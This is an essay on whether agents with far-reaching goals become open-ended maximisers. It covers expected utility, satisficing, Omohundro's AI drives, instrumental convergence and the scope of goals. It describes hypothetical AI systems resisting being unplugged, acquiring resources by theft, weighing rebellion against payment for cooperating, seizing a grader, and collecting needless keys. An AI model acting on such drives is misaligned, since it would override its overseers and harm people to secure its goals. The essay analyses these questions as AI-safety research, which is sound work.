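# Do Agents with Large, Long-Term Goals Become Maximisers Whatever They Value?

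## What is being asked about agency, scope and maximising

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A person is an agent, and so, to some degree, is a company or a chess program. Most goals are small, such as getting a sandwich or winning at chess, but some reach across the world and far into the future, such as ending malaria or stabilising the climate. How agents with such large goals behave is a long-running dispute. Some writers expect any such agent to become a maximiser, trying to get as much as it can of whatever it values. Others think that this depends on the goal, or that an agent can aim very high and still settle for enough. The dispute is liveliest in AI safety, where people worry about capable systems with far-reaching goals, but it applies equally to a charity or a philanthropist.

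Much of the disagreement comes from the word "maximiser", which has at least three meanings. Three imaginary managers, each with a fund to spend on trees, help separate them. The capped planter wants to plant 10,000 trees, the boundless planter wants to plant as many as possible, and the forest keeper wants to keep an existing forest healthy. The definitions would apply unchanged if the manager were a computer program.

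### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the boundless planter, the simplest rule gives one point for every hundred trees, so 10,000 trees score 100 and 20,000 score 200. The capped planter's rule is the same up to 10,000 trees, but trees beyond that add no points, so 20,000 trees also score 100. The forest keeper's rule might score each possible future by the share of its years in which the forest is in good condition. The number of trees planted doesn't affect the score.

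Managers rarely know what a plan will deliver, so the theory works with expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where U(o) is the utility of outcome o and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A.

Suppose the fund has two plans. A local nursery will deliver 9,000 trees for certain. A shipment of cheap imported seedlings has an even chance of yielding 20,000 trees or 4,000. For the boundless planter, the nursery is worth 90 and the imports are worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120, so she chooses the imports. For the capped planter, the nursery is also worth 90, but the imports are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, because trees beyond 10,000 add nothing to her utility, so she chooses the nursery. Each planter has chosen the option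 with the higher expected utility under her own utility function.

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though it has rivals. The numbers it assigns to outcomes carry more information than a ranking does. An earlier version of the entry shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The best outcome is staying dry without an umbrella, followed by staying dry with one, then getting wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

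On the other hand, multiplying every score by ten, or adding fifty to each, changes no decision. So a high utility isn't in itself a large amount of anything, and an agent cannot stockpile it. Utility also need not rise in proportion to quantity. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The preferences need not be selfish either. The planters' scores count trees, not the pleasure the planters take in them.

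### Three senses of maximising

The weakest sense is as-if maximising, which means behaving in a way that fits some utility function, whether or not the agent has one. Suppose the forest keeper abandons the forest and spends a year walking in circles round the car park. She perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of steps and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that for any history of behaviour there could be a utility function that rates that history above all others. Its companion piece, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Every agent is a maximiser in this sense, and so are many things that nobody would call agents, so we can't use the claim to predict how an agent will behave.

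The claim that an agent maximises some function predicts its behaviour only if there are limits on what counts as a different outcome. Suppose only trees and money matter, and more money is better. A manager who pays to swap one plan for another, pays again for a third and pays once more to return to the first has lost money, and no permitted function makes that the best choice. Without such limits, the loss is easy to explain away. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes the worry that a theorist can remove any circle of preferences by splitting an outcome in two, for instance into "this option when the alternative is b" and "this option when the alternative is c". Several philosophers conclude that the theory needs another principle about which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

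Expected utility maximising is a stricter standard, which requires an agent always to choose the option with the highest expected utility by its own utility function. How much stricter it is depends on what makes a function the agent's own, and Thoma distinguishes two views. Realists hold that utility measures something psychological, usually the strength of a desire, so the boundless planter can have a utility function and fail to live up to it, for example by taking the nursery's 9,000 trees out of nervousness. Constructivists hold that the function is a convenient summary of preferences that already fit together. On their view, an agent maximises automatically if its preferences obey the theory's rules, and otherwise has no utility function to maximise. The expected utility sense therefore requires much more than the as-if sense for a realist, but only a little more for a constructivist.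 The constructivist still requires orderly preferences across the options an agent might face, which is a stronger demand than that a function can be invented afterwards to fit one history.

Neither view requires the manager to do any arithmetic. She can follow a rule of thumb and still choose the option that scores highest, and a theory that is useful for judging decisions may be a poor guide to making them. The theory rules out certain combinations of preferences, but she otherwise chooses her own goals, including how many trees are enough.

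Open-ended maximising means putting ever more resources into getting more of something, without a stopping point. Most people picture this when they hear the word "maximiser", and the boundless planter fits it. After planting one hillside she moves on to the next, and when the hillsides run out she has reason to raise money for more land.

The capped planter is not an open-ended maximiser. Once she knows that 10,000 trees are in the ground, every further plan scores 100, the same as going home. She can have maximised expected utility at every step and still be finished. Her utility function leaves her indifferent between going home and planting more, but even a slight preference for saving the fund's money would send her home. If there is a one in a hundred chance that only 9,000 trees survived, however, her expected utility is 99.9, and a thousand spare trees would be worth a tenth of a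 point to her. Whether she plants them depends on what else she cares about. An agent that cared about nothing else would keep taking such precautions for as long as any doubt remained, and some of those who expect every wide goal to produce a maximiser base their argument on that possibility. So the capped planter shows that an agent can maximise expected utility without being an open-ended maximiser, but not that every goal with a numerical target prevents open-ended maximising.

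The capped planter can stop because her utility function goes flat at a level she can reach. Bounded utility, which cannot rise above a fixed limit however good the outcome, is not enough by itself. Suppose another planter's utility from n trees is 100 × n/(n + 10,000). She scores 50 for 10,000 trees, 90 for 90,000 and 99 for 990,000, and she never reaches 100. One more tree always adds something, so if she cares about nothing else she has no reason ever to stop.

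An agent can also be a maximiser in the sense that it never stops pursuing its goal, yet be bad at maximising expected utility. Suppose a boundless planter, who will never stop planting, always chooses the plan with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Someone offers her a 1% chance of 100,000 trees and otherwise none, which is worth 10 points by her own function. She takes it over the imported seedlings, which are worth 120.

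As for the forest keeper, her task has no end date, and she could carry it out as an expected utility maximiser. But a healthy forest isn't a growing pile. In a quiet decade she might spend much the same sum each year. (How large a reserve she would want against fires, pests and hostile neighbours is harder to say.)

Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a standard, called the aspiration level, without requiring the best one. A satisficing manager with an aspiration level of 8,000 trees could sign with the nursery as soon as she saw its offer and leave the other envelopes unopened. This is roughly how the economist Herbert Simon described choice.

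The satisficer is easy to confuse with the capped planter, since both will at some point stop seeking more. The capped planter's goal has a ceiling, but below it she still insists on the best available plan. The satisficer will accept a plan that is good enough, and she could do so even if her goal had no ceiling.

### Agency, and the scope of a goal

A further question is how much of an agent the manager is. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, a series of essays on the risks from advanced AI, begins his account of agency by distinguishing the goals a system was designed or selected to do well at from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. Insects can help run complex societies through instincts that evolution gave them, without needing to want a well-run colony. The dispute about maximisers is mainly about goals that agents themselves have.

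For a system to be directed at goals of its own, Ngo proposes, it needs a set of abilities:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it decides between plans by the value of the outcomes they produce;
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects at great distances and over long times;
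- coherence: it is unified behind the one plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change, where a more rigid system would repeat itself.

Each of these comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point without claiming it is complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator that steers drivers away from traffic jams has a little consequentialism and not much else. People do well on most of the list, but they lose some coherence when they feel conflicted, and they are far from fully consequentialist because they also follow rules against certain acts regardless of the results. In describing scale, Ngo uses "sensitive" to mean only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes affect what the agent chooses now.

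Scale in this list is a trait of the agent. Goals differ in reach too, and AI safety researchers call a goal broad in scope when it covers long stretches of time, large scales, many kinds of task or situations without precedent. It also counts as broader if it still applies where the agent could achieve it to an extreme degree, or where the agent has only a small chance of affecting it at all. The boundless planter's goal is broad on nearly every count. The forest keeper's may be confined to one valley and yet run for centuries. The capped planter's looks narrow, a season's work on a few hillsides, but it is easy to widen: 10,000 trees in every country on Earth, all to be standing in a thousand years. That would be an enormously ambitious goal, and it would still have a ceiling. Breadth of scope and open-endedness are therefore separate matters, at least on paper. (Ngo adds that the same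 words can express a broad goal or a narrow one, depending on how much ordinary context the agent takes for granted.)

Many people spend their lives trying to change the world through science, business or politics, and a few hope to make a difference centuries from now, although evolution never selected people for caring about events on that scale. Ngo takes this as a reason to think that AI systems trained on small tasks could also come to hold large goals.

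Agency and maximising are different properties, and a system can have a lot of one with little of the other. A spreadsheet that lists every planting plan and highlights the one with the highest expected number of trees always picks the maximum, but it has no model of itself and cannot generate a plan that nobody typed in. A manager who plans for decades, revises her plans after every drought and returns the leftover money when the forest is good enough is a highly capable agent, but she maximises nothing in the open-ended sense, and perhaps nothing in the expected utility sense either. Ngo declines to define agency through expected utility for two reasons. The first is the twitching-creature problem. If practically any behaviour maximises some function, the definition doesn't help anyone predict what an agent will do. The second is that a system can be trying to achieve a goal without taking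 the best actions for it, and finding out what such a system is trying to do requires looking at how it thinks as well as what it does.

Agency and maximising are still somewhat connected. Consequentialism and coherence, as Ngo describes them, involve judging which plan is best and then uniting behind it, so an agent that fully had both traits would look much like an expected utility maximiser. Someone who expects AI systems to become more agentic can reasonably expect them to become more like maximisers too. But open-ended maximising doesn't follow from the list, because the best plan for planting 10,000 trees comes to an end.

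If we set aside the as-if sense as trivial, three answers remain. The first is that wide-reaching goals make any agent a maximiser, because consistent choice pushes it towards maximising expected utility and nearly every large goal goes better with more resources. On this view, even the forest keeper ends up wanting land and money as much as the boundless planter does. The second is that it depends on what the agent wants, because more is always better only for some goals, understood in some ways. The third is that an agent can be ambitious without maximising in either the expected utility or the open-ended sense, by setting itself a high standard and accepting an option that meets it.

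## The view that wide-reaching goals make any agent a maximiser

People who expect every wide-reaching goal to produce a maximiser doubt that the forest keeper would stay within her modest budget if she became far more capable. Most of them work on the risks of advanced AI, so their examples are usually machines. But their reasoning is about goals and means, so it should apply to any agent that is capable enough.

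### Omohundro's basic AI drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the same few tendencies. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear without anyone programming them in, unless something explicitly counteracted them. An advanced system would try to understand and improve itself, to express its goals as a utility function and to protect that function from change. It would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

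Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has reason to stop people from unplugging it. Computing power, chess books and tutors would improve its play, so it has reason to get money, and its utility function attaches no penalty to robbing a bank. It would resist an attempt to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also look for a faster algorithm early, because finding one takes effort once and helps in every later game. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources.

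Almost any other goal could replace chess in that sentence, because most goals take matter, energy, space and time, and having more of these usually allows a better result. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Omohundro also expected these systems to become expected utility maximisers, whatever they were at first. In a 2008 talk, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he warned that others can exploit an agent with circular preferences, like the manager who paid three times to end up with her first plan. He relied on a theorem which, as he put it, shows that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Competitors in a market only punish the weaknesses they have found so far. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove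 the others too, if it could do so cheaply. (Philosophers dispute whether consistent choice really requires expected utility maximising.)

Omohundro's point about exploitation therefore supports expected utility maximising, and his point about resources supports open-ended maximising. But the robot in the 2013 example has the goal of winning as many games as possible, which was open-ended from the start. A robot with the goal of winning ten games would have reason to get resources only while they improved its chances of winning ten. The same goes for the capped planter and her 10,000 trees.

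In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an ordinary AI design could end up with these drives, which they considered nearly certain because each change makes the system better at achieving its original goal. The strong claim is that such a system very probably would have the drives, which they thought required further assumptions. They used human beings as a test. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, then people should show the drives too, yet many people reject high-powered careers and some avoid learning on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, warned that the more learned people were, the fitter they were to act for Satan.

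A reader of their piece objected that someone who gives up some mental sharpness for pleasure is only spending a means on an end, like spending wages on a holiday. That seems right, and it weakens the human examples. Their point about utility functions is harder to answer. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes, so an agent that isn't yet a maximiser and doesn't fully understand its own values could sensibly decide that becoming one is too dangerous. It might also lose too little to exploitation in practice to justify the change. They still thought Omohundro's agents were useful as a simplified model, much like economists' supply and demand curves, because designers can ask how a particular system would differ from it.

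In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, whatever they want from life, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's version, now known as instrumental convergence, holds that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He allowed that extra resources are sometimes not worth the effort of acquiring them, for instance when the agent lacks efficient technology or when rivals have already taken what there is. But he also gave a reason why capping an agent's goal might not stop it from acquiring more.

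### The argument from remaining doubt

Bostrom imagined an expected utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check would add much less expected utility than the one before, but if checking had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility, the agent would keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

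The capped planter can face the same problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that she scores 100 if at least 10,000 trees are alive and 0 otherwise. She is 99% sure she has succeeded. Each inspection, with replanting where necessary, divides the chance of failure by ten.

| Inspections | Chance of success | Expected utility | Gain from the latest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.9 |
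| 2 | 99.99% | 99.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 99.999 | 0.009 |

All the inspections she could ever make are together worth less than one point. But each is worth something, so if making them requires giving up nothing else she values, an expected utility maximiser has no reason to stop.

Now suppose that each inspection takes money or time that she values at a tenth of a point. The first inspection adds 0.9 points, so she makes it. The second would add only 0.09, so she stops at 99.9%. In general, the nth inspection adds 9/10ⁿ points, and she continues only while this exceeds the value of the money or time it takes. Even if she valued that at a millionth of a point, a hundred thousand times less, she would make only five more inspections, stopping after the sixth.

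However, an agent has this reason to stop checking only if checking takes away from something else it cares about. People stop checking that they have locked the front door because they have a bus to catch. An agent that wants nothing except its 10,000 trees, and has resources to spare, has no such reason to stop checking them.

The resources needed for each inspection could also keep falling. If each inspection takes a twentieth of the resources of the one before but brings a tenth of the benefit, then each brings more benefit for the resources used than the last. Bostrom had reason to expect something similar, because a very advanced agent could build one spacecraft that copies itself and then collect the resources of other star systems with little further effort. He concluded that even an agent that cared only about its home planet might gather resources from far beyond it, to calculate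 better ways of using the planet and to build stronger defences around it. On this reasoning, the forest keeper would have a reason to use the whole galaxy's resources to protect the forest.

Gathering resources can endanger the goal as well as secure it. Suppose the planter has reached 99.9%, and seizing a neighbour's land for a reserve nursery would add 0.09 points. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that the neighbour burns the plantation down in revenge, she loses about 0.1 points on average, so it is better to leave him alone. An agent that others can still hurt should therefore often stop early. This reply has little force for an agent without serious rivals, the case that worried Bostrom most.

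Nate Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, illustrated the problem with an enchanted broom that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom would spill any amount of water on the floor to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. Soares compared this with a human utility function, which also gives −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death, among many other terms. With those terms, the last fraction of a percent is rarely worth pursuing. He contrasted the broom's goal with a "task", a goal limited in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled and the effort it takes.

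Making a goal longer-term strengthens the argument from remaining doubt, even if the number of trees stays the same. If the planter's goal is to have 10,000 trees standing on 1 June, nothing she does after that date can affect whether she met it. But if she wants the trees to stand for a thousand years, she can go on protecting them throughout that time.

Another proposal is to let the agent stop once success is likely enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a system whose goal is met once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, so it has no need to keep recounting them. Bostrom considered a similar threshold of 95% in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom objected that the AI might reach 95% by a method no human would have thought of. Danaher did not know what to make of this objection. It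 seems to be a separate worry from maximising, since an agent could use a strange and dangerous method to reach 95% and still stop there.

The argument from remaining doubt assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and is meant to show that this leads to open-ended maximising. The agent keeps increasing its security without limit, though the number of trees can stay at 10,000. The argument works if the agent has a single goal and a long horizon, extra resources keep getting easier to acquire, and gathering them doesn't put the goal at risk. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may well stop gathering resources.

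### The argument from persistence

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the more basic objection that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" (quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book). He sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, he argues, the urge to dominate came from natural selection. His objection raises the question of why a very capable system would have strong goals of its own, but it doesn't weaken the arguments above, which begin with an agent that already has a goal.

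One answer is that an agent can't achieve hard, long-term results without behaving as if it wanted something. Over a project of many years, plans fail for reasons nobody foresaw, so a system will finish only if it keeps noticing obstacles, finding ways round them and returning to the same target. From the outside this looks like wanting, whatever is happening inside the system. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, didn't need to care about chess to beat the world champion in 1997.

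Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restate the argument in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI could possibly cure Alzheimer's disease without tenacity, strategy or initiative in designing its own experiments, because a few simple drug discoveries might be enough. Curing cancer seems to them more likely to require those traits, though they find it hard to be sure. They are more confident that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system with an extremely deep understanding of biochemistry. They say OpenAI's o1 model already showed some driven behaviour, and they expect more as companies push AI towards harder problems.

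Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution. Early humans who kept trying for a sharper axe or a hot meal did better than those who sat idle. These desires helped people leave descendants, though they weren't desires for descendants, and much later people with the same desires invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training could likewise make an AI persistent without making it pursue what its trainers intended.

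Persistence requires more than as-if maximising. The creature that only twitches would not look for a way round a wall put in front of it. A persistent agent would, so an observer can predict what it will do in situations that haven't arisen yet. Persistence also requires less than expected utility maximising, because a planter can return to her hillside after every drought and still choose a second-rate plan each time.

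Persistence also doesn't have to be open-ended. The planter who replants after every drought can stop once 10,000 trees are standing. The argument supports persistence until the agent reaches its target, but it needs a further premise to show that the agent would keep going afterwards. The argument from remaining doubt could supply one, if its own conditions hold. A goal that never ends, such as keeping a forest healthy, could also keep the agent going, although it would require lasting attention and not necessarily ever more land.

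The tenacity may also belong to an organisation. Yudkowsky and Soares credit humanity's great feats of science and engineering to tenacious individuals and institutions. An institute can spend forty years on one disease while its staff go home at six and change jobs every few years. If AI systems worked in the same way, each could do a limited piece of work and none would need to care about the whole. But the organisation they formed would still have to pursue its target through every setback, so the question of how this larger agent behaves would remain.

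### The argument that indifference is rare

Some AI safety researchers think that a capable agent would find more to do even after it had met its target. They argue that an agent is rarely indifferent between two options, because it must either have no reason to favour one of them or have reasons that all cancel out. It is even rarer for an agent to have no option that it prefers to the default, meaning whatever happens if it doesn't act, because the default would have to seem at least as good to the agent as everything else it could do. A more capable agent can think of more alternatives, so it is more likely to find one that it prefers to the default.

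For illustration, suppose the capped planter has finished, has money left and can think of 10,000 further projects. Each has an independent one in a thousand chance of appealing to her more than going home. The chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. She may have been hired to care only about the trees, but her values can still guide her in a situation nobody planned for. For example, she might want to see a bare island turn green.

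But the projects are not independent. If she would rather save the money, or dislikes interfering with other people's islands, every project becomes less attractive at once. Exact indifference is rare, but that also makes it unlikely that she is exactly indifferent between going home and carrying on. If she even slightly prefers home, she will go home unless some project is good enough to outweigh that preference. What an agent does therefore depends a good deal on whether it gives any weight to leaving things as they are.

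The alternative she prefers may also be a small one, such as going home by way of the bakery. Preferring something to the default leads her to do something ambitious only if her values also reach across large scales and big projects appeal to her more than small ones. Even an agent that always had another project would not be maximising any single thing. It might plant an island, then learn the cello. The argument comes closest to supporting open-ended maximising when combined with Omohundro's point about resources, because an agent with an endless series of projects would have a lasting use for money and land.

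The argument's starting point is also open to doubt, because it treats having no preference as an exact tie, which the slightest extra reason would break. Someone choosing between life as a forester and life as a lawyer may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after the law firm adds ten pounds to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly tied, the ten pounds would have decided it. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, the person ranks neither as better and doesn't rank them as equally good. If a capable mind can have incomplete preferences, it may often lack a preference between acting and leaving things alone, without needing an improbable exact tie.

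## The view that it depends on what the agent wants

The arguments for expecting an open-ended maximiser are much stronger for a chess robot that wants as many wins as possible than for one that wants only ten. Some researchers conclude that how an agent behaves depends on the form of its goal. They can accept that a capable agent will maximise expected utility, but they doubt that this alone makes it an open-ended maximiser, because that also depends on whether the goal has a ceiling, how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes, and whether the goal still applies when circumstances change.

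### Goals with a ceiling

Suppose someone offers both planters a choice between 10,000 trees for certain and a 1% chance of 10 million trees, and otherwise none. For simplicity, we can score one point per tree, which doesn't affect either planter's decision. The certain trees are worth 10,000 points to either planter. The gamble is worth 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 points to the boundless planter, so she takes it, even though she will probably end up with no trees. To the capped planter, 10 million trees are worth no more than 10,000 trees, so the gamble is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points and she refuses it.

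If the prize rose to 10 billion trees, the gamble's value would rise to 100 million for the boundless planter but stay at 100 for the capped planter. Both maximise expected utility, but only the boundless planter would give up a sure success for a small chance of controlling most of the world's land.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies a similar contrast to an AI that is deciding whether to rebel. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Forethought suggests training AIs so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the last, whatever else they value. One example is the utility function

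$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5, even if success brings unlimited wealth. Now suppose people offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is the better choice if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

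and an offer of about $394 is enough. For an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

Like the planter whose score never reaches 100, this expected utility maximiser would keep picking up free, safe money, but it has little reason to risk what it has for more. This reluctance stops protecting people if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. No payment is then large enough to make it cooperate, and Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs could be in this position. An AI that is too easily satisfied, on the other hand, might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

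In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related proposal to give AIs what they want when this is easy to do. If an AI wanted a grader to give its work a high score, for example, developers could simply award the score. Redwood warns that this can't work indefinitely if such AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity. One possible reason is the argument from remaining doubt, since an AI that powerful might take over the grader to make sure of its score.

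### How far ahead the agent cares

An agent whose goal has no ceiling might still spend everything now instead of saving. Suppose the boundless planter's fund grows by 5% a year and the price of a tree stays the same, so she can plant now or save for a year and plant 5% more. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, a tree planted next year is worth 1/1.10 as much to her as one planted today. Saving for a year multiplies the value of her fund by 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95, so she plants now. If she discounts at 1%, saving multiplies the value by 1.05/1.01, or about 1.04, so she builds up the fund first.

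After a hundred years, the fund would buy about 131 times as many trees as now. The patient planter, who discounts at 1%, would value this about 49 times as much as planting now, while the impatient planter would value it about a hundredth as much. During that century, an observer could easily mistake the patient planter for someone who only wanted money. If the rates never changed and she had no deadline, she would never plant, because waiting another year would always be better. In practice, growth would probably slow or land would become scarce.

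Whether to save also depends on the risk of theft and the rate of return. If there is a 4% chance each year that someone steals the whole fund, each year of saving multiplies its value by 0.96 × 1.05/1.01, which is just under 1, so even the patient planter should plant now. But an agent that can earn 12% a year should save even if it discounts at 10%. A much more capable agent could find better investments and protect them from thieves, so it might build up resources even at a discount rate that keeps an ordinary manager from doing so.

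A long horizon doesn't always require a growing fund either. The forest keeper cares about what happens to her forest over centuries, but if its upkeep costs £50,000 a year, a £1 million fund earning 5% a year will pay for it indefinitely, barring disasters.

An agent with a short horizon can also hoard resources for a long time. A planter might always care equally about every tree planted in the next five years and not at all about later ones. This year, her best plan is to save for five years and then plant. Next year, her five years start again, so her best plan is to postpone planting by another year. She could go on hoarding for decades without ever caring about anything more than five years away, unless she noticed the pattern and committed herself to a planting date. A fixed deadline would prevent this, because the time left gets shorter each year.

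The same reasoning applies to survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to stay switched on. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that this reason lasts only as long as the errand. They worry more about broad-scope goals, which could give an agent reasons to survive and gather resources on a much larger scale.

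### Whether the goal applies outside its usual setting

Ngo has also used coffee to make a different point, about how people understand their goals. Suppose you could raise your chance of getting a coffee by 1% by ordering ten coffees instead of one. You might order just one to save money. But even if money didn't matter, you might think of your goal as getting a coffee, not as making it as certain as possible that you get one. Similarly, someone who wants to put a cup on a table, but discovers that she would have to bring about world peace first, will give up on moving the cup.

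Ngo thinks this is how concepts work, and that it needn't come from having safe values. People understand a goal against a background of ordinary circumstances, and they notice when those circumstances no longer hold. Some people have goals that they would pursue in any circumstances, and an AI could too. But it could also have a goal with the same wording that applied only within reasonable limits.

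A reader challenged Ngo with a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which an AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to work on it. Ngo replied that the story leaves out how the AI got its goal. If developers reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it might learn to solve problems by any means possible, or it might learn to solve them by thinking about them. Only a system with the first goal would have a reason to take over the solar system. Ngo was unsure which goal training would usually produce, but the second seemed more natural to him for tasks like solving a particular problem or managing a particular factory.

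Such a limit differs from a ceiling because the agent can still maximise within it. A chess program can search for the best move and play far better than any human while considering only legal moves. Bribing the referee is not among the options it searches, so it would have no use for money however skilled it became at choosing moves.

Another reader suggested that the two mathematical systems might have the same goal and differ only in how agentic they are, since the one that takes over the solar system considers a much wider range of plans. If so, the limit could disappear as the system became more capable. Ngo conceded that the scale of a goal depends partly on how the agent thinks about it. When the first reader objected that an AI would need common sense to recognise an absurd situation, Ngo answered that common sense is useful for nearly everything, and that a system trained to follow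 instructions will do well only if it understands what people mean. That seems right about understanding, but it leaves open whether a system that knows its plan is absurd would care.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Writers often use the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler pointed out that it could equally well have a small one. Google's translation system, for example, aims only to translate the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't change that. Drexler argued that for a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing lasting resources brings no net benefit and wastes resources that the task could use. Developers who train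 a system hard for such a task can remove this waste, including any planning that goes beyond the task.

However, the task has to be limited in time and resources as well as in subject. Drexler recalled a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that playing the best possible game of chess could require turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The task is only one game, but "best possible" sets no limit on the time or equipment used. Playing against a clock on a fixed computer would limit both.

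Drexler believed that essentially all practical tasks have natural limits or can be given them. Even a large service breaks down into jobs such as asking users what they want, choosing a suitable system, supplying its resources and checking its work. Each job comes to an end, so nobody doing the work would need a large goal. But we can infer little from this about what an agent with a large goal would do. Drexler also expected a whole economy of AI services to drift towards preserving itself and acquiring resources, as economies already do, although he thought it misleading to treat this drift as the will of a single agent.

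### Small goals that grow

Ceilings, deadlines and ordinary settings help only if they remain part of the agent's goal. Ngo and colleagues think they often won't. Humans evolved, and grow up, seeking the approval of the people around them, but many now seek it from strangers around the world or even from future generations, using new methods such as social media.

Ngo and colleagues give two further reasons to expect the same of AI systems. First, a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a neural network to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Second, developers may train systems directly on long and varied tasks, such as scientific research or running large organisations, in which case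 the goals would not have to grow much.

The point about simplicity weakens the hope that the form of a goal will keep an agent in check. "Plant trees" is simpler than "plant 10,000 trees by 1 June using the money in the fund". The number, the deadline and the budget are extra restrictions that would stop the planter, and a learning process that favours simple goals might lose any of them.

Ngo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which something like this happened. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it went on collecting extra keys for no further purpose, even though it needed only one per box.

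Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such examples. The key collector was very simple and had seen few situations. He expects mistakes of this kind to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He also notes that any current language model can explain why collecting useless keys is a bad idea. But an explanation is weak evidence about what the model would do, since people can explain why gambling is a bad idea and still gamble.

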